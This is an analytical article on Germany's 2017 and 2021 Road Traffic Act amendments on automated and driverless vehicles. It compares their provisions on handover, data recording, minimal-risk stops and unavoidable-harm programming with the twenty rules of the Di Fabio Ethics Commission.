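# From Di Fabio's ethics rules to German law: the 2017 and 2021 Road Traffic Act amendments

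## The commission, its twenty rules and the order of events

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, StVG) governs which motor vehicles may use public roads and who is liable for the harm they cause. Parliament amended it in 2017 to cover cars that can drive themselves while a driver stands ready to take over, and again in 2021 to cover vehicles without a driver. In June 2017, shortly before the first amendment took effect, a government commission led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio published twenty ethical rules for automated driving. The federal government welcomed the rules and promised to make some of them binding. Whether it did so, and how much the commission influenced the statute, can be judged mainly by comparing the dates and wording of the rules and the amendments.

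### The commission

The federal minister of transport and digital infrastructure appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to work out the ethical guidelines that such driving needs. It first met on 30 September 2016. According to the commission's report, which the German federal government later annexed to its published response (Bundesregierung, 2017), guidelines were needed because the software of the time could not prevent every accident on roads shared by automated and ordinary vehicles. Programmers therefore had to decide in advance how a vehicle would behave when harm threatened.

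Di Fabio, by then a professor of public law in Bonn, chaired the fourteen-member commission. The other legal members were Dirk Heckmann, who taught public and internet law in Passau; Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer in Würzburg; and Kay Nehm, a former federal prosecutor general who presided over the German traffic-law conference. Matthias Lutz-Bachmann directed a humanities research college in Frankfurt, Christoph Lütge held a chair of business ethics in Munich, and Anton Losinger was auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. The technical members were Manfred Broy, founding president of Bavaria's centre for digitalisation; Henning Kagermann, president of the national academy of engineering; and Armin Grunwald, who ran the Bundestag's office for technology assessment. Renata Jungo Brüngger, the Daimler board member for integrity and law, and Ulrich Eichhorn, head of research and development at Volkswagen,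 represented the car industry. August Markl represented the motorists' club ADAC, and Klaus Müller the consumer federation vzbv.

Five working groups prepared the material:

- unavoidable harm, under Hilgendorf
- availability, security and economics of data, under Heckmann
- interaction between human and machine, under Grunwald
- ethical questions beyond road traffic, under Lutz-Bachmann
- responsibility for software and infrastructure, under Kagermann

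The two carmakers, the motorists' club and the consumer federation did not head any of the groups. The full commission met five times at the ministry in Berlin and went out once in test vehicles from several manufacturers. In January 2017 it held a separate hearing of outside experts. They included the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations (where every available manoeuvre harms someone or something the law protects), officials responsible for data protection and IT security, and a representative of the car-industry association VDA. A head of department from the ministry also came and explained the government's aims.

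The commission wrote mainly about two kinds of vehicle that were not yet on sale, those that take over the whole driving task in particular settings and those with no driver at all. It conceded that some of its assumptions went beyond what the technology could do. No car in 2017 could reliably estimate the consequences of two alternative collisions and compare them.

### The twenty rules

The rules fill four pages of the report. By subject they fall into these groups:

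- Purpose and approval (rules 1 to 6): safety as the first aim, official approval and control, less harm than human drivers cause, and doubts about any legal duty to use fully automated vehicles.
- Unavoidable harm (rules 7 to 9): human life before animals and property, the limits of programming for dilemma situations, and the treatment of possible victims.
- Responsibility and liability (rules 10 and 11).
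- Public information, and independent review of programming guidelines (rule 12).
- Central traffic control, IT security and vehicle data (rules 13 to 15).
- Control and handover between driver and system, and a safe state in emergencies (rules 16, 17 and 19).
- Learning systems (rule 18) and the education of users (rule 20).

Some of the commission's twenty rules are flat prohibitions, while others only call something desirable or defensible. None bound manufacturers or authorities without legislation.

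### What the two Acts permit

The 2017 Act, formally the Eighth Act amending the Road Traffic Act, permits the use of cars with a highly or fully automated driving function. Such a function takes over the driving, but a human driver remains responsible for resuming control. The driver must use the function as its maker intended. As an example, the transport ministry (BMV) describes someone who turns to the children in the back seat until the system signals that a human should take over. The reinsurer Gen Re explained at the time that whoever switches the function on remains the driver in law, even with both hands off the wheel. The cars also record when the system was active, for use after an accident. The permission had little practical effect at first, because the United Nations regulation with the necessary technical requirements took effect only in January 2021, and then only for motorways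 at up to 60 km/h. *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2026 survey by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), reports that Mercedes-Benz and BMW later obtained approvals for production cars but announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems, citing high cost and weak demand.

The automation levels can be confusing because sources number them on different scales. Gen Re wrote in 2017 that the Act covered levels 3 and 4, using a German scale of the time. The research service places the 2017 Act at level 3 alone on the international scale of the engineering association SAE, which has since replaced the German one. The 2021 Act covers level 4.

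The second statute, the Autonomous Driving Act, permits vehicles with an autonomous driving function to travel without a driver in a defined operating area, which is a stretch of public road that an authority has approved for the purpose. The ministry had in mind shuttle buses, goods traffic between distribution centres, services for off-peak hours and automated parking. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the government's bill, assumed in its cost estimate that private citizens would not own such vehicles in the foreseeable future, though nothing in the text excludes private owners. A Technical Supervisor, a natural person outside the vehicle, can deactivate it or approve a manoeuvre but does not have to watch the journey continuously.

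§ 1e(1) sets four conditions for driverless operation, and all of them must hold:

1. The vehicle meets the technical requirements in § 1e(2), which include the clause on unavoidable harm.
2. It has an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA).
3. It runs in an approved defined operating area.
4. It has the ordinary registration that every motor vehicle needs for public roads.

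Under the bill, only state authorities could approve an operating area. The Bundestag transport committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), widened the third condition so that approval can also come from a federal authority or, on trunk roads under federal administration, from the federal infrastructure company. A 2022 government regulation set out the detailed approval rules.

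### The order of events

The first bill was already going through Germany's two federal legislative chambers while the Ethics Commission was still at work. The Bundestag is the elected parliament, and the Bundesrat represents the state governments.

- 25 January 2017: the government put forward its draft, by the account of the digital-industry association BVDW.
- 20 February 2017: the bill appeared as Bundestag paper 18/11300.
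- 10 March 2017: the Bundesrat welcomed the bill but wanted clear rules on responsibility. Its opinion stands in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes* (2017).
- 20 March 2017: the transport committee heard experts, as the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017) records.
- 30 March 2017: the Bundestag passed the bill. The governing coalition had made extensive changes, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Weltweit erstes Gesetz zum automatisierten Fahren heute im Bundestag beschlossen* (2017), a statement by one of the coalition's party groups.
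- 12 May 2017: the Bundesrat consented.
- 20 June 2017: the Ethics Commission presented its report, whose printed version bears only the month.
- 21 June 2017: the 2017 Act took effect. KriPoZ's *Editorial* (2017), in a criminal-policy journal, gives the reference in the Federal Law Gazette: 2017, part I, page 1648.
- 24 August 2017: the transport ministry sent the government's action plan, its response to the commission, to the Bundestag, which printed it as paper 18/13500.

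The text of the 2017 Act had been final for almost twelve weeks by the day of the report, and neither chamber had the finished rules when it voted. The commission could conceivably have influenced the Act informally, since the ministry that hosted it was also responsible for road traffic law, and a senior ministry official had briefed its members in January. But the action plan describes the 2017 Act as a change already made, on which further legislation could build.

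The second bill came more than three and a half years after the report:

- 10 February 2021: the cabinet adopted the bill. Two days later it went to the Bundesrat as especially urgent.
- 9 March 2021: Chancellor Angela Merkel sent the bill to the Bundestag, where it became paper 19/27439.
- 25 March 2021: the Bundestag debated it for the first time. The Bundesrat gave its opinion the next day.
- 3 May 2021: the transport committee heard eight experts, from road-safety bodies, research institutes, public transport, the law and the consumer federation vzbv.
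- 19 May 2021: the committee recommended an amended version.
- 20 May 2021: the Bundestag passed it, as the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) records.
- 28 May 2021: the Bundesrat consented.
- 12 July 2021: the Act bears this date, which Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, give with its gazette reference.
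- 28 July 2021: the Act took effect, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), a legal notice. The bill provided for this on the day after promulgation, which puts publication in the gazette at 27 July.

In committee in 2021, the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD, voted for the amended bill together with the liberal FDP. The right-wing AfD and the left-wing Die Linke voted against, and the Greens abstained. The AfD thought the bill left open who pays when the driving software causes damage, and asked whether the government planned a catalogue of driving situations for certification. Die Linke objected that the bill did nothing about cyberattacks and did not rule out private cars. The Greens wanted a separate legal basis for private owners, more responsibility for manufacturers and stricter data protection. The clause on unavoidable harm was the part of the bill closest to what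 had made the Ethics Commission known, but the party groups did not mention it in their recorded statements, so it apparently did not divide them.

### What the government promised in August 2017

The action plan contains seven undertakings, most of them broad. The government would keep road traffic law under review, balance safety data against drivers' control of their own data, continue the public debate and work for international standards. It would also develop a catalogue of traffic scenarios for a neutral body still to be chosen, and create the conditions for a public institution to accompany further study of dilemma situations. Finding out what became of the catalogue and the institution requires looking at the later law on oversight.

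The most concrete undertaking stands last. The Bundesregierung would advance a legal framework for programming driving computers, one that made the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents binding. The plan then spells out what should apply:

- Vehicles must avoid such situations as far as possible.
- Preventing injury to people always comes before preventing damage to property.
- Any classification of people by personal characteristics is impermissible.

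This list omits two other prohibitions in the commission's rule 9. One forbids offsetting victims, that is, treating the death of some people as justified because it saves others. The other forbids people who helped create a traffic risk from sacrificing non-involved parties, meaning people who are threatened by the risk but did not help create it. The omission is probably not an oversight, because the government's summary of the report, two pages earlier in the same paper, mentions both.

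The opening sentence of the government's promise refers to the commission's principles for unavoidable accidents in general, which on a generous reading includes all of rule 9. On a stricter reading, the government committed itself only to what it listed. It gave no reason for the shorter list. A plausible reason is that the commission had not finished discussing victim numbers. The commission reported no full consensus on whether a vehicle should save as many people as possible when several are already in danger, and asked for further study, which the government promised in a separate item. However, this open question concerned an exception to the ban on offsetting victims and did not include the protection of non-involved parties. The stricter reading seems safer for judging whether the government kept its word.

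### Three tests of influence

A reader can compare any provision of the two Acts with the matching rule by checking which came first, whether the explanatory memorandum cites the rule, and whether their wording agrees.

The order of events can rule out influence more easily than it can establish it. The commission's report appeared in June 2017, so it did not shape the text that the Bundestag had passed in March. All twenty rules came before the 2021 Act and could have influenced it, but the timing is weak evidence that they did, because manufacturers, ministries and other countries' regulators were working on the same problems in the years between.

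The explanatory memorandum, the government's printed reasons for a bill, is better evidence, and German lawyers use it to interpret the statute. According to the Library of Congress, the 2021 memorandum says that the requirements for the accident-avoidance system take account of the commission's findings. Such a citation may be partly for show, since a government benefits from an ethics commission's support. An explanatory memorandum also covers only the bill as the government introduced it. The Bundestag changed the text in both years, and the reasons for those changes are in the committee reports.

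Shared wording is stronger evidence that the statute drew on the commission's rules when the phrase is unusual. "Protection of human life" could come from almost any German legal text. The commission drew on older law, above all the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act. That judgment forbids sacrificing innocent people to save others, and legislators could have used it without reading the commission's rules. A common source is much less likely to explain a distinctive term that appears first in the rules and then in the statute, or an omission that the statute shares with the action plan. If the statute omits exactly what the action plan had already left out, the selection probably dates from August 2017.

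## The 2017 amendment: who is driving, and when control is handed back

Three provisions of the 2017 Act determine who is responsible for the driving at any moment. § 1a lists what the car must be able to do, § 1b sets out what the driver may and must do, and § 63a specifies what the car must record. They largely overlap with the commission's rules on control, handover, the safe state and user education (rules 16, 17, 19 and 20).

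Although the commission focused on levels 4 and 5 of automation, its rules can still be compared with an Act that kept a driver in every car. *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving* (Böning and Canny, 2021) describes level 4 as full automation in which the system can still order the driver to take over. Rules 16 and 17 also deal expressly with cars that have a driver.

### What the car must be able to do

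§ 1a(1) limits the driver to the intended use, and § 1a(2) lists six things that the car's equipment must be able to do:

1. control the car, including steering and speed, once the driver has switched the function on
2. obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers while it does so
3. let the driver override it or switch it off at any time
4. recognise when the driver needs to take the controls
5. signal this visibly, audibly, by touch or in some other perceptible way, with sufficient time in reserve before it gives up control
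6. warn the driver about any use that contradicts the manufacturer's system description

The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in that description that the car meets these conditions. The function must also comply with international technical rules that apply in Germany, or have an exemption under EU type-approval law. Ordinary assistance systems do not qualify. A driver who looks away while using one may still be acting negligently, according to the German federal government's evaluation of the 2017 rules, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021).

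Rule 16 requires that people can tell at every moment whether the driver or the system has control. The Act largely meets this requirement: the driver can always override the system and remains the driver in law while it is on. But none of the six conditions expressly requires the car to display which mode it is in. Two of the six experts at the transport committee's hearing in March 2017 had asked for such a display, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017). They were Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer on the Ethics Commission, and Jürgen Bönninger, an engineer who ran the vehicle-data company FSD.

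The fifth condition corresponds to rule 17 but is weaker. The rule calls for a design that practically excludes an abrupt handover, while the Act requires "sufficient" time without specifying a number of seconds. Under rule 17, systems should also adapt to the way people communicate, rather than making people adapt to them. The Act only offers a choice of signals. The Bundesrat had suggested requiring several signals together, in case a distracted driver missed one, but parliament did not adopt the suggestion.

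### The driver's right to look away

While the function is on, § 1b(1) allows the driver to turn away from the traffic and the controls, but the driver must stay alert enough to take over at any time. Under § 1b(2), the driver must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when the driver notices, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for the function's intended use no longer hold.

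The government's bill had contained only the duties. Markus Schäpe of the motorists' club ADAC told the committee that ADAC members wanted to rely on the system without fear of prosecution or damages claims, and he asked for an explicit right to look away. Parliament added this right to the bill. The ADAC's position paper *Automatisiertes Fahren* (2019) accordingly states that motorists may turn away.

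It remained unclear how alert a driver has to be while looking away. In its opinion on the bill, the Bundesrat considered three readings of "obvious circumstances". If drivers had to monitor the traffic throughout, a speed sign that the system had missed would count as obvious. If they had to monitor it only part of the time, sudden snowfall would count. If they could turn away altogether, only something like every warning light in the car flashing would count. The Bundesrat also found the bill's time limits too soft and proposed a minimum of human reaction time (1.5 to 2 seconds) plus a safety margin.

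Kirsten Lühmann of the SPD said at the hearing that a driver cannot be ready to take over, or notice obvious facts, without paying some attention. Bönninger wrote that the bill in effect still required drivers to monitor the car, and that it mainly relieved manufacturers of liability.

Hilgendorf conceded much of this. Lawyers would normally define "obvious" as whatever a careful driver would notice, but nobody yet knew what a careful driver of such a car does, so the definition was circular. He still advised against a longer statutory text, because lawyers would then argue that anything it left out did not count. He preferred to rely on examples in the explanatory memorandum and on case law, which is how courts work out negligence in other fields. Bönninger also opposed a fixed number of seconds, since one function might need 4 and another 28.

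The reply is legally sound, but it offers little help to a driver who wants to know beforehand whether watching a film or taking a nap is acceptable. It also depends on cases arising. § 1c required an evaluation of the rules, which the government delivered in April 2021. By then, no car with a § 1a function had been registered in Germany, and the government knew of no application for type approval. It suggested that the reasons were the late UN regulation and the effort needed to bring the technology to maturity. The evaluation therefore could not draw on German drivers' experience. On the disputed wording, the government explained only that "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which has to be judged case by case.

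### A handover that ends in a crash

Suppose a driver on a motorway switches on an automated driving system intended for that road and starts reading. The system detects roadworks it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over. The driver keeps reading, and the car crashes.

| Moment | The car | The driver | The record under § 63a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on | Takes over the driving and must obey traffic rules | Must check that the function is intended for this road | Position and time of the change of control |
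| Reading | Must recognise when it needs the driver | May read, but must stay able to notice a request or obvious trouble | No entry, unless a technical fault occurs |
| Request | Must leave sufficient time before giving up control | Must take over without culpable hesitation | Position and time of the request |
| No response | Should keep driving until the driver can take over | Is in breach once the hesitation becomes culpable | No change of control |

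The outcome depends on the time between the request and the crash. If it was twenty seconds and the driver finished the page, the driver has probably broken § 1b(2). If it was one second, the driver hardly had time to look up, and the suspicion is that the system did not leave sufficient time. Many cases between these two are hard to judge. Herbert Behrens of Die Linke cited studies that put the time a driver needs to grasp the situation at 4 to 40 seconds. Longer warnings are technically demanding. Joachim Damasky of the car-industry association VDA said that the sensors would have to monitor the distance the car covers during the warning. At 120 km/h, that is about 330 metres in ten seconds.

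The record would show who had control and when the takeover request came. Investigators would need other evidence to establish the moment of impact and what the driver was doing. Section 63a also does not require the car to store the reason for the request. The Bundesrat had wanted the reason recorded because a dirty speed sign calls for a less urgent reaction than an imminent collision.

The record is least useful when the driver has a duty to take over without a request from the system. If heavy snow had begun to fall and the system had made no request, the driver might still have had to take over under the second part of § 1b(2), yet the record would show only uninterrupted automated driving. Rule 16 called for responsibilities to be clear at every moment and for their allocation to be stored, above all at handovers. § 63a meets this requirement for handovers that the system starts, which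 is the closest match between the 2017 Act and the four rules.

A car must delete the entries after six months, or after three years if it was involved in an accident. The bill had set only a general maximum of three years, which critics at the hearing compared to blanket data retention. Peter Büttgen, from the office of the federal data protection commissioner, thought four time-stamped facts were enough for questions of liability: the person drove, the machine drove, the machine signalled for a handover, or it malfunctioned. The Act's list is similar but adds the car's position.

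### If nobody takes over

Rule 19 requires a vehicle to reach a safe state in an emergency without human help. The 2017 Act has no such requirement. Stephan Kühn of the Greens noticed the gap in the bill and asked what would happen if the driver could not respond. Bönninger answered that, after a reasonable time, the car would have to brake, stop and switch on its hazard lights. Damasky said manufacturers would ensure this, with the car steering to a hard shoulder where there was one. Both referred to technical rules then under discussion at the United Nations, and parliament left the matter to those rules.

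The UN regulation on motorway systems did provide this protection, by requiring the car to begin a stopping manoeuvre if the driver ignores a request to take over, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Since § 1a makes compliance with such regulations a condition, a car approved under this one has to meet the substance of rule 19. However, the German statute itself does not guarantee the safeguard, which depends on an international technical text.

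In rule 20, the commission wanted driving schools to teach the proper use of automated systems and examiners to test it. The Act's provisions on automated driving give drivers a system description and a warning against misuse, but they do not cover training. The 2021 bill required manufacturers to offer courses to the people who operate driverless vehicles, but not to learner drivers.

### Whether the commission shaped the Act

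Parliament passed the Act before the commission reported, so any influence must have come informally, while the bill was pending. The committee had invited Di Fabio to its hearing, but he cancelled at short notice. Hilgendorf attended, and Behrens asked him whether the commission's results could still be included in the legislation.

His answer in the Deutscher Bundestag's transcript is the best available evidence. He called the bill a minimal draft and said many more rules would have to follow, in which lawmakers could take account of the commission's work. He said the commission was discussing dilemma situations at length and was not considering changes to liability or data protection law. Some members had been a little disappointed that the government did not wait, which he attributed to professorial sensitivities. Kühn, however, thought it was a problem that the commission's results would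 probably come after the vote.

A comparison of the bill with the Act shows what parliament changed, and the hearing often shows who had asked for it:

- "In good time" became "with sufficient time in reserve". Ulrich Lange of the CDU/CSU said at the hearing that this change was already under consideration.
- Drivers gained the right to look away, which Lange had also raised and the ADAC supported.
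- The list of permitted signals became open-ended. Bönninger had warned that the narrower list might exclude useful ones.
- The rules on recording became more precise, after criticism from the Bundesrat, the data protection commissioner's office and the law professor Volker Lüdemann.

The warning against misuse is the provision most plausibly linked to a commission member. Hilgendorf suggested warning a driver who moves to the back seat and falls asleep, and the Act requires a warning about improper use. But he suggested this as his own improvement to the bill, three months before the commission presented its rules, and Damasky had similar plans for the industry's cars.

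Much of the remaining overlap probably arose because some of the same people were involved in both processes. Büttgen and Damasky briefed the commission in January 2017 and advised the committee in March, while the ADAC's president sat on the commission and its lawyer was at the hearing. The bill may even have influenced the commission, since the bill's duty to record handovers was public four months before rule 16. Similar content does not show that the commission shaped the 2017 Act, and Hilgendorf's testimony suggests that it did not.

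### The minimal-risk condition in the 2021 Act

A driverless vehicle has nobody in the driving seat to fall back on, so the 2021 Act had to regulate what its predecessor had left to technical rules. Under the bill that the Bundesregierung introduced, a vehicle must put itself into a minimal-risk condition in any of these cases:

- It could continue only by breaking traffic law.
- The Technical Supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people.
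- It reaches the limits of its system or of its operating area, or a technical fault impairs its driving.
- The Technical Supervisor deactivates it.
- Its radio link fails, or someone gains unauthorised access to the link.

The Technical Supervisor must then contact any occupants immediately. The bill defined the condition by its purpose of ensuring the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. The Act as passed adds the safety of occupants to that purpose, and its definition also states that the vehicle stops at the safest available place and turns on its hazard lights.

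In substance this is rule 19 plus the definition the commission had hoped for, although the commission wanted a uniform definition and this one is German. The wording suggests another source, because the commission wrote of a "safe state". "Minimal-risk" was already an engineering term in 2017, and a UN working group on steering systems was using it in draft rules for when a driver fails to respond. The commission may have strengthened the demand, but legislators could have taken both the idea and the term from the engineers.

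## The 2021 clause on unavoidable harm and personal characteristics

A vehicle can reach a minimal-risk condition only if it has time to stop safely. When it does not, § 1e(2) no. 2 of the Road Traffic Act limits how a manufacturer may program a driverless vehicle to choose between harms. This clause covers the same subject as the Ethics Commission's rules 7 to 9, and parts of it follow their wording closely.

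### What the clause requires

The vehicle must obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers, and it must have an accident-avoidance system. In close translation, the requirements for that system are:

- (a) It aims at avoiding and reducing harm.
- (b) If harm to one or another protected interest is unavoidable, it considers how important each interest is, and protecting human life comes first.
- (c) If danger to one human life or another is unavoidable, it provides for no further weighting by personal characteristics.

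A protected interest (Rechtsgut) is anything the law shields from harm, such as life, health or property. Part (b) covers conflicts between different kinds of interest, and part (c) covers conflicts between human lives. "Further" in (c) means beyond the priority that (b) gives to life. Part (c) refers to danger rather than harm, so it applies even when each manoeuvre carries only a risk of killing someone.

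*The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) quotes the German text of the clause, which shows that parliament did not change its substance. The bill's explanatory memorandum is therefore still a good guide to it. In the memorandum, the federal government wrote that the clause should take account of the commission's "essential finding" on dilemma situations, and cited rule 7. It gave age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. Rule 9 lists the same examples in the same order, although the government did not cite that rule. Older constitutional case law can hardly explain this overlap, so the government very probably took the list from the commission.

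### Comparison with rules 7, 8 and 9

Rule 7 begins by giving human life top priority among protected interests when danger is unavoidable, and part (b) repeats this almost word for word. The rule's second sentence requires systems to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents personal injury, but the Act has no equivalent. Under the Act, a vehicle that must either break a pedestrian's leg or wreck a car has to decide by the "importance" of the two interests. That surely favours protecting the pedestrian, but it is less explicit than the rule or the government's promise in the action plan.

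In Rule 8, the commission warned that a genuine choice between one life and another depends on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so it cannot be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable, and a court decides this afterwards in light of the circumstances. The commission doubted that such judgments could be turned into general instructions for software, and partly for this reason it wanted a federal agency to learn from accidents.

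The government partly agreed. It wrote in the memorandum that rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, and it considered an abstract, general rule more suitable because it could set a framework for programming. This is a fair answer for part (c), which excludes one reason for choosing whom to hit but does not prescribe the choice. The commission itself laid down general prohibitions in rule 9. The answer would be less convincing for a law that required vehicles to save the larger group.

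Rule 9 has four sentences, and only the first has a clear counterpart in the Act:

1. The rule strictly forbids any distinction by personal characteristics in unavoidable accidents. Part (c) adopts the ban, but only for cases in which lives are in danger. Read literally, it does not cover a choice between two people who would each suffer a minor injury.
2. The rule forbids offsetting victims. The Act contains no such ban.
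3. The rule allows that general programming to reduce the number of injured people may be justifiable. The Act does not expressly permit this. Part (a) requires less harm, but does not define harm by the number of people hurt.
4. The rule forbids people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing non-involved parties. The clause gives non-involved parties no special protection.

Non-involved people do appear in § 1e(2) no. 5, which requires a vehicle to refuse a dangerous manoeuvre that the Technical Supervisor specifies. The government explained that this rule also serves the aims of no. 2. But no. 5 applies only to manoeuvres the Supervisor specifies, and it protects road users and non-involved people equally.

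The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), or AFGBV, later filled part of the gap. It sets out how driverless vehicles obtain approval. If a vehicle can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, the regulation forbids ranking the protection of those people below that of the occupants. Lawyers have called this the "Mercedes rule", after a Mercedes representative's statement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first.

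The Act omits the same two prohibitions as the action plan, and the three parts of the clause roughly match the three items on the plan's list. The government had probably chosen which parts of rule 9 to use by August 2017, almost four years before the Bundestag voted.

### Human dignity and the number of victims

The federal government based the clause on the guarantees of human dignity in Article 1(1) and of life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The leading judgment on how these guarantees apply when saving some people could mean killing others is the Federal Constitutional Court's decision of February 2006 on the Aviation Security Act. That Act had allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft if the hijackers meant to use it against people on the ground. The court struck down this power, holding that the state would be treating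 the innocent people on board as mere objects in an operation to rescue others, even if they had only a short time left to live.

A ban on choosing victims by age or sex follows easily from this reasoning, since dignity belongs to everyone equally. A rule about numbers is harder to derive, and the commission's report contains arguments on both sides. The commission followed the 2006 judgment but also noted that programmers do not know who the victims will be. If a program lowers the risk equally for every road user, it is beforehand in the interest of everyone, including the people it later harms. The commission thought such programming might be compatible with human dignity.

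The commission still refused to conclude that a vehicle may kill one person to save several. Its members disagreed only about people who are already in danger. If a vehicle is about to hit three people and can steer to hit only one of them, nobody outside the group becomes a victim, and the commission thought that minimising deaths might be permissible. Steering onto the pavement and hitting a fourth person would be different, because that person was safe before.

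The case for counting victims rests on the differences between a car and a hijacked aircraft. Shooting down an aircraft deliberately kills particular people with near certainty, whereas a car's software compares uncertain risks of the kind all road users face every day. The European Convention on Human Rights also obliges states to protect life, which could support a program that saves more people overall. Hilgendorf suspects that treating one life as equal to any number of lives may be tenable only while such cases remain textbook examples.

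This argument relies on everyone benefiting equally, but a program that favours larger groups does less for people who usually walk alone than for people who walk with others. The person on the pavement would also still face a new danger only because they are outnumbered. Surveys find that most people would save the larger group, but a majority preference does not determine what a constitutional right allows.

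Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the court in rejecting any offsetting of lives, but they call for a clear statement because developers need to know what to program. They also argue that companies lack the moral legitimacy to decide such questions where ethics gives no clear answer. Lütge, one of these colleagues, had helped write the commission's more detailed rules. They partly answer their own call by noting that, while driverless vehicles mainly serve public and corporate transport in limited areas, cases of unavoidable harm are rare and the need for a clear statement is less urgent. That justifies some delay, but in the meantime manufacturers have to decide how to treat group size.

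### Four cases

| The vehicle must hit | The commission's rules | German law since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| A parked car or a pedestrian | Hit the car (rule 7) | Hit the car, under part (b) |
| A child or an old person | Age must not count (rule 9) | Age must not count, under part (c) |
| One person or three | No offsetting; general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable; no consensus if all are already in danger | No express rule; part (a) favours less harm, within the limits of human dignity |
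| A bystander, or an obstacle that would kill its passenger | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice a non-involved bystander (rule 9) | The bystander's protection must not rank below the passenger's, under the AFGBV |

The parked car is an easy case only if it is empty and hitting it would not endanger the vehicle's own passengers. Otherwise, the first case becomes the fourth.

In the second case, neither text specifies what the vehicle should do. A manufacturer can still use the distance to each person, the chance of stopping in time, or a fixed instruction to brake in lane. In the third case, part (c) does not prohibit counting people, because the size of a group is not anyone's personal characteristic, so any prohibition would have to come from the constitution.

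The AFGBV is weaker than rule 9 on the fourth case. A program that protected the passenger and the bystander equally would satisfy the regulation but could still sometimes steer at the bystander, a sacrifice that rule 9 forbids outright. However, the regulation also protects other road users, including those who helped create the danger.

Kriebitz and colleagues add another case, a choice between a jaywalker and someone obeying the law. They object that the Act does not define personal characteristics and that law-abiding behaviour may or may not be one. The memorandum's examples help a little, because all of them are features of a person, whereas crossing on red is something a person does. On that reading, part (c) does not prevent a vehicle from sparing the law-abiding pedestrian, and the fourth sentence of rule 9 might even support it. But the memorandum's list is open-ended, and no provision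 of the clause allows a vehicle to steer at someone because they committed a traffic offence.

### When age predicts injury

The ban is harder to apply when a personal characteristic helps to predict how badly someone will be hurt. Take an invented example. A vehicle cannot stop in time and has two possible manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A has a 0.20 chance of hitting a younger adult, and manoeuvre B has a 0.15 chance of hitting an old person. Suppose that such a collision kills a younger adult with probability 0.10 and an old person with probability 0.30. Expected deaths are the chance of a collision multiplied by the chance that it is fatal:

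- A: 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.020
- B: 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

A is the better choice. If the software ignores age and uses 0.10 for both people, A stays at 0.020 while B falls to 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015, so B becomes the better choice. Using age changes who faces the danger, and in this example it protects the old person. The choice switches from B to A once the assumed fatality risk for the old person exceeds about 0.13, so even a small difference in assumed frailty matters.

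One can reasonably argue that this is not a forbidden weighting. The calculation counts every death equally and uses age to predict the likely injury, not to value one life above another. Part (a) requires the system to reduce harm, which it can do better with more accurate predictions. The AFGBV also requires the vehicle to carry out a "risk weighing" before it chooses a manoeuvre.

The opposing argument starts from the wording. Part (c) has no exception for predictions, and rule 9 forbids "any distinction". The memorandum's examples include physical constitution, which covers frailty. Being young and robust is the only reason the younger adult in the example faces a 0.20 chance of being hit. If the rule permitted this, manufacturers could use injury statistics to bring age and sex back into the choice.

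The second reading is safer for a manufacturer, though no court appears to have decided the point. It allows injury predictions based on speed, angle of impact and whether someone is in a car or on foot. It also allows the vehicle to recognise children. The German traffic code requires drivers to take special care around children and older people, for example by slowing down, and a driverless vehicle must obey the same rules. Part (c) applies only once danger to one life or another is unavoidable.

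### Vehicles outside the clause

The clause applies only to vehicles with an autonomous driving function. Cars with a highly or fully automated driving function fall under § 1a, which has no such provision, although their software may also have to react to an obstacle before the driver can take over.

Under § 1k of the bill, vehicles of the armed forces, federal and state police, civil protection, fire brigades and rescue services may deviate from the technical requirements, but only as far as strictly necessary. The vehicles must serve official tasks and be built or equipped for them, and their operators must give due regard to public safety. The accident-avoidance system is one of the technical requirements, so § 1k appears to cover it. But it is hard to imagine a police or rescue task that requires choosing victims by age, and the constitution binds public authorities in any case.

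The Federal Motor Transport Authority can also exempt test vehicles from § 1e. During such tests, a qualified Technical Supervisor must be on site and monitor the vehicle continuously.

### Declaration and testing

Approval begins with the manufacturer, which must make a binding declaration under § 1f(3) no. 4, both to the authority and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets all the requirements of § 1e(2). The Bundesregierung expected that the authority could not yet check every technical requirement and was willing to accept the declaration instead for a transitional period.

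The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr made the process more specific in the AFGBV. To avoid collisions, the vehicle must follow these steps, as far as the state of the art allows:

1. It detects other road users, non-involved people, animals and objects.
2. It predicts how they will move and weighs the risks to all protected interests, applying § 1e(2) no. 2.
3. It carries out a suitable manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving.

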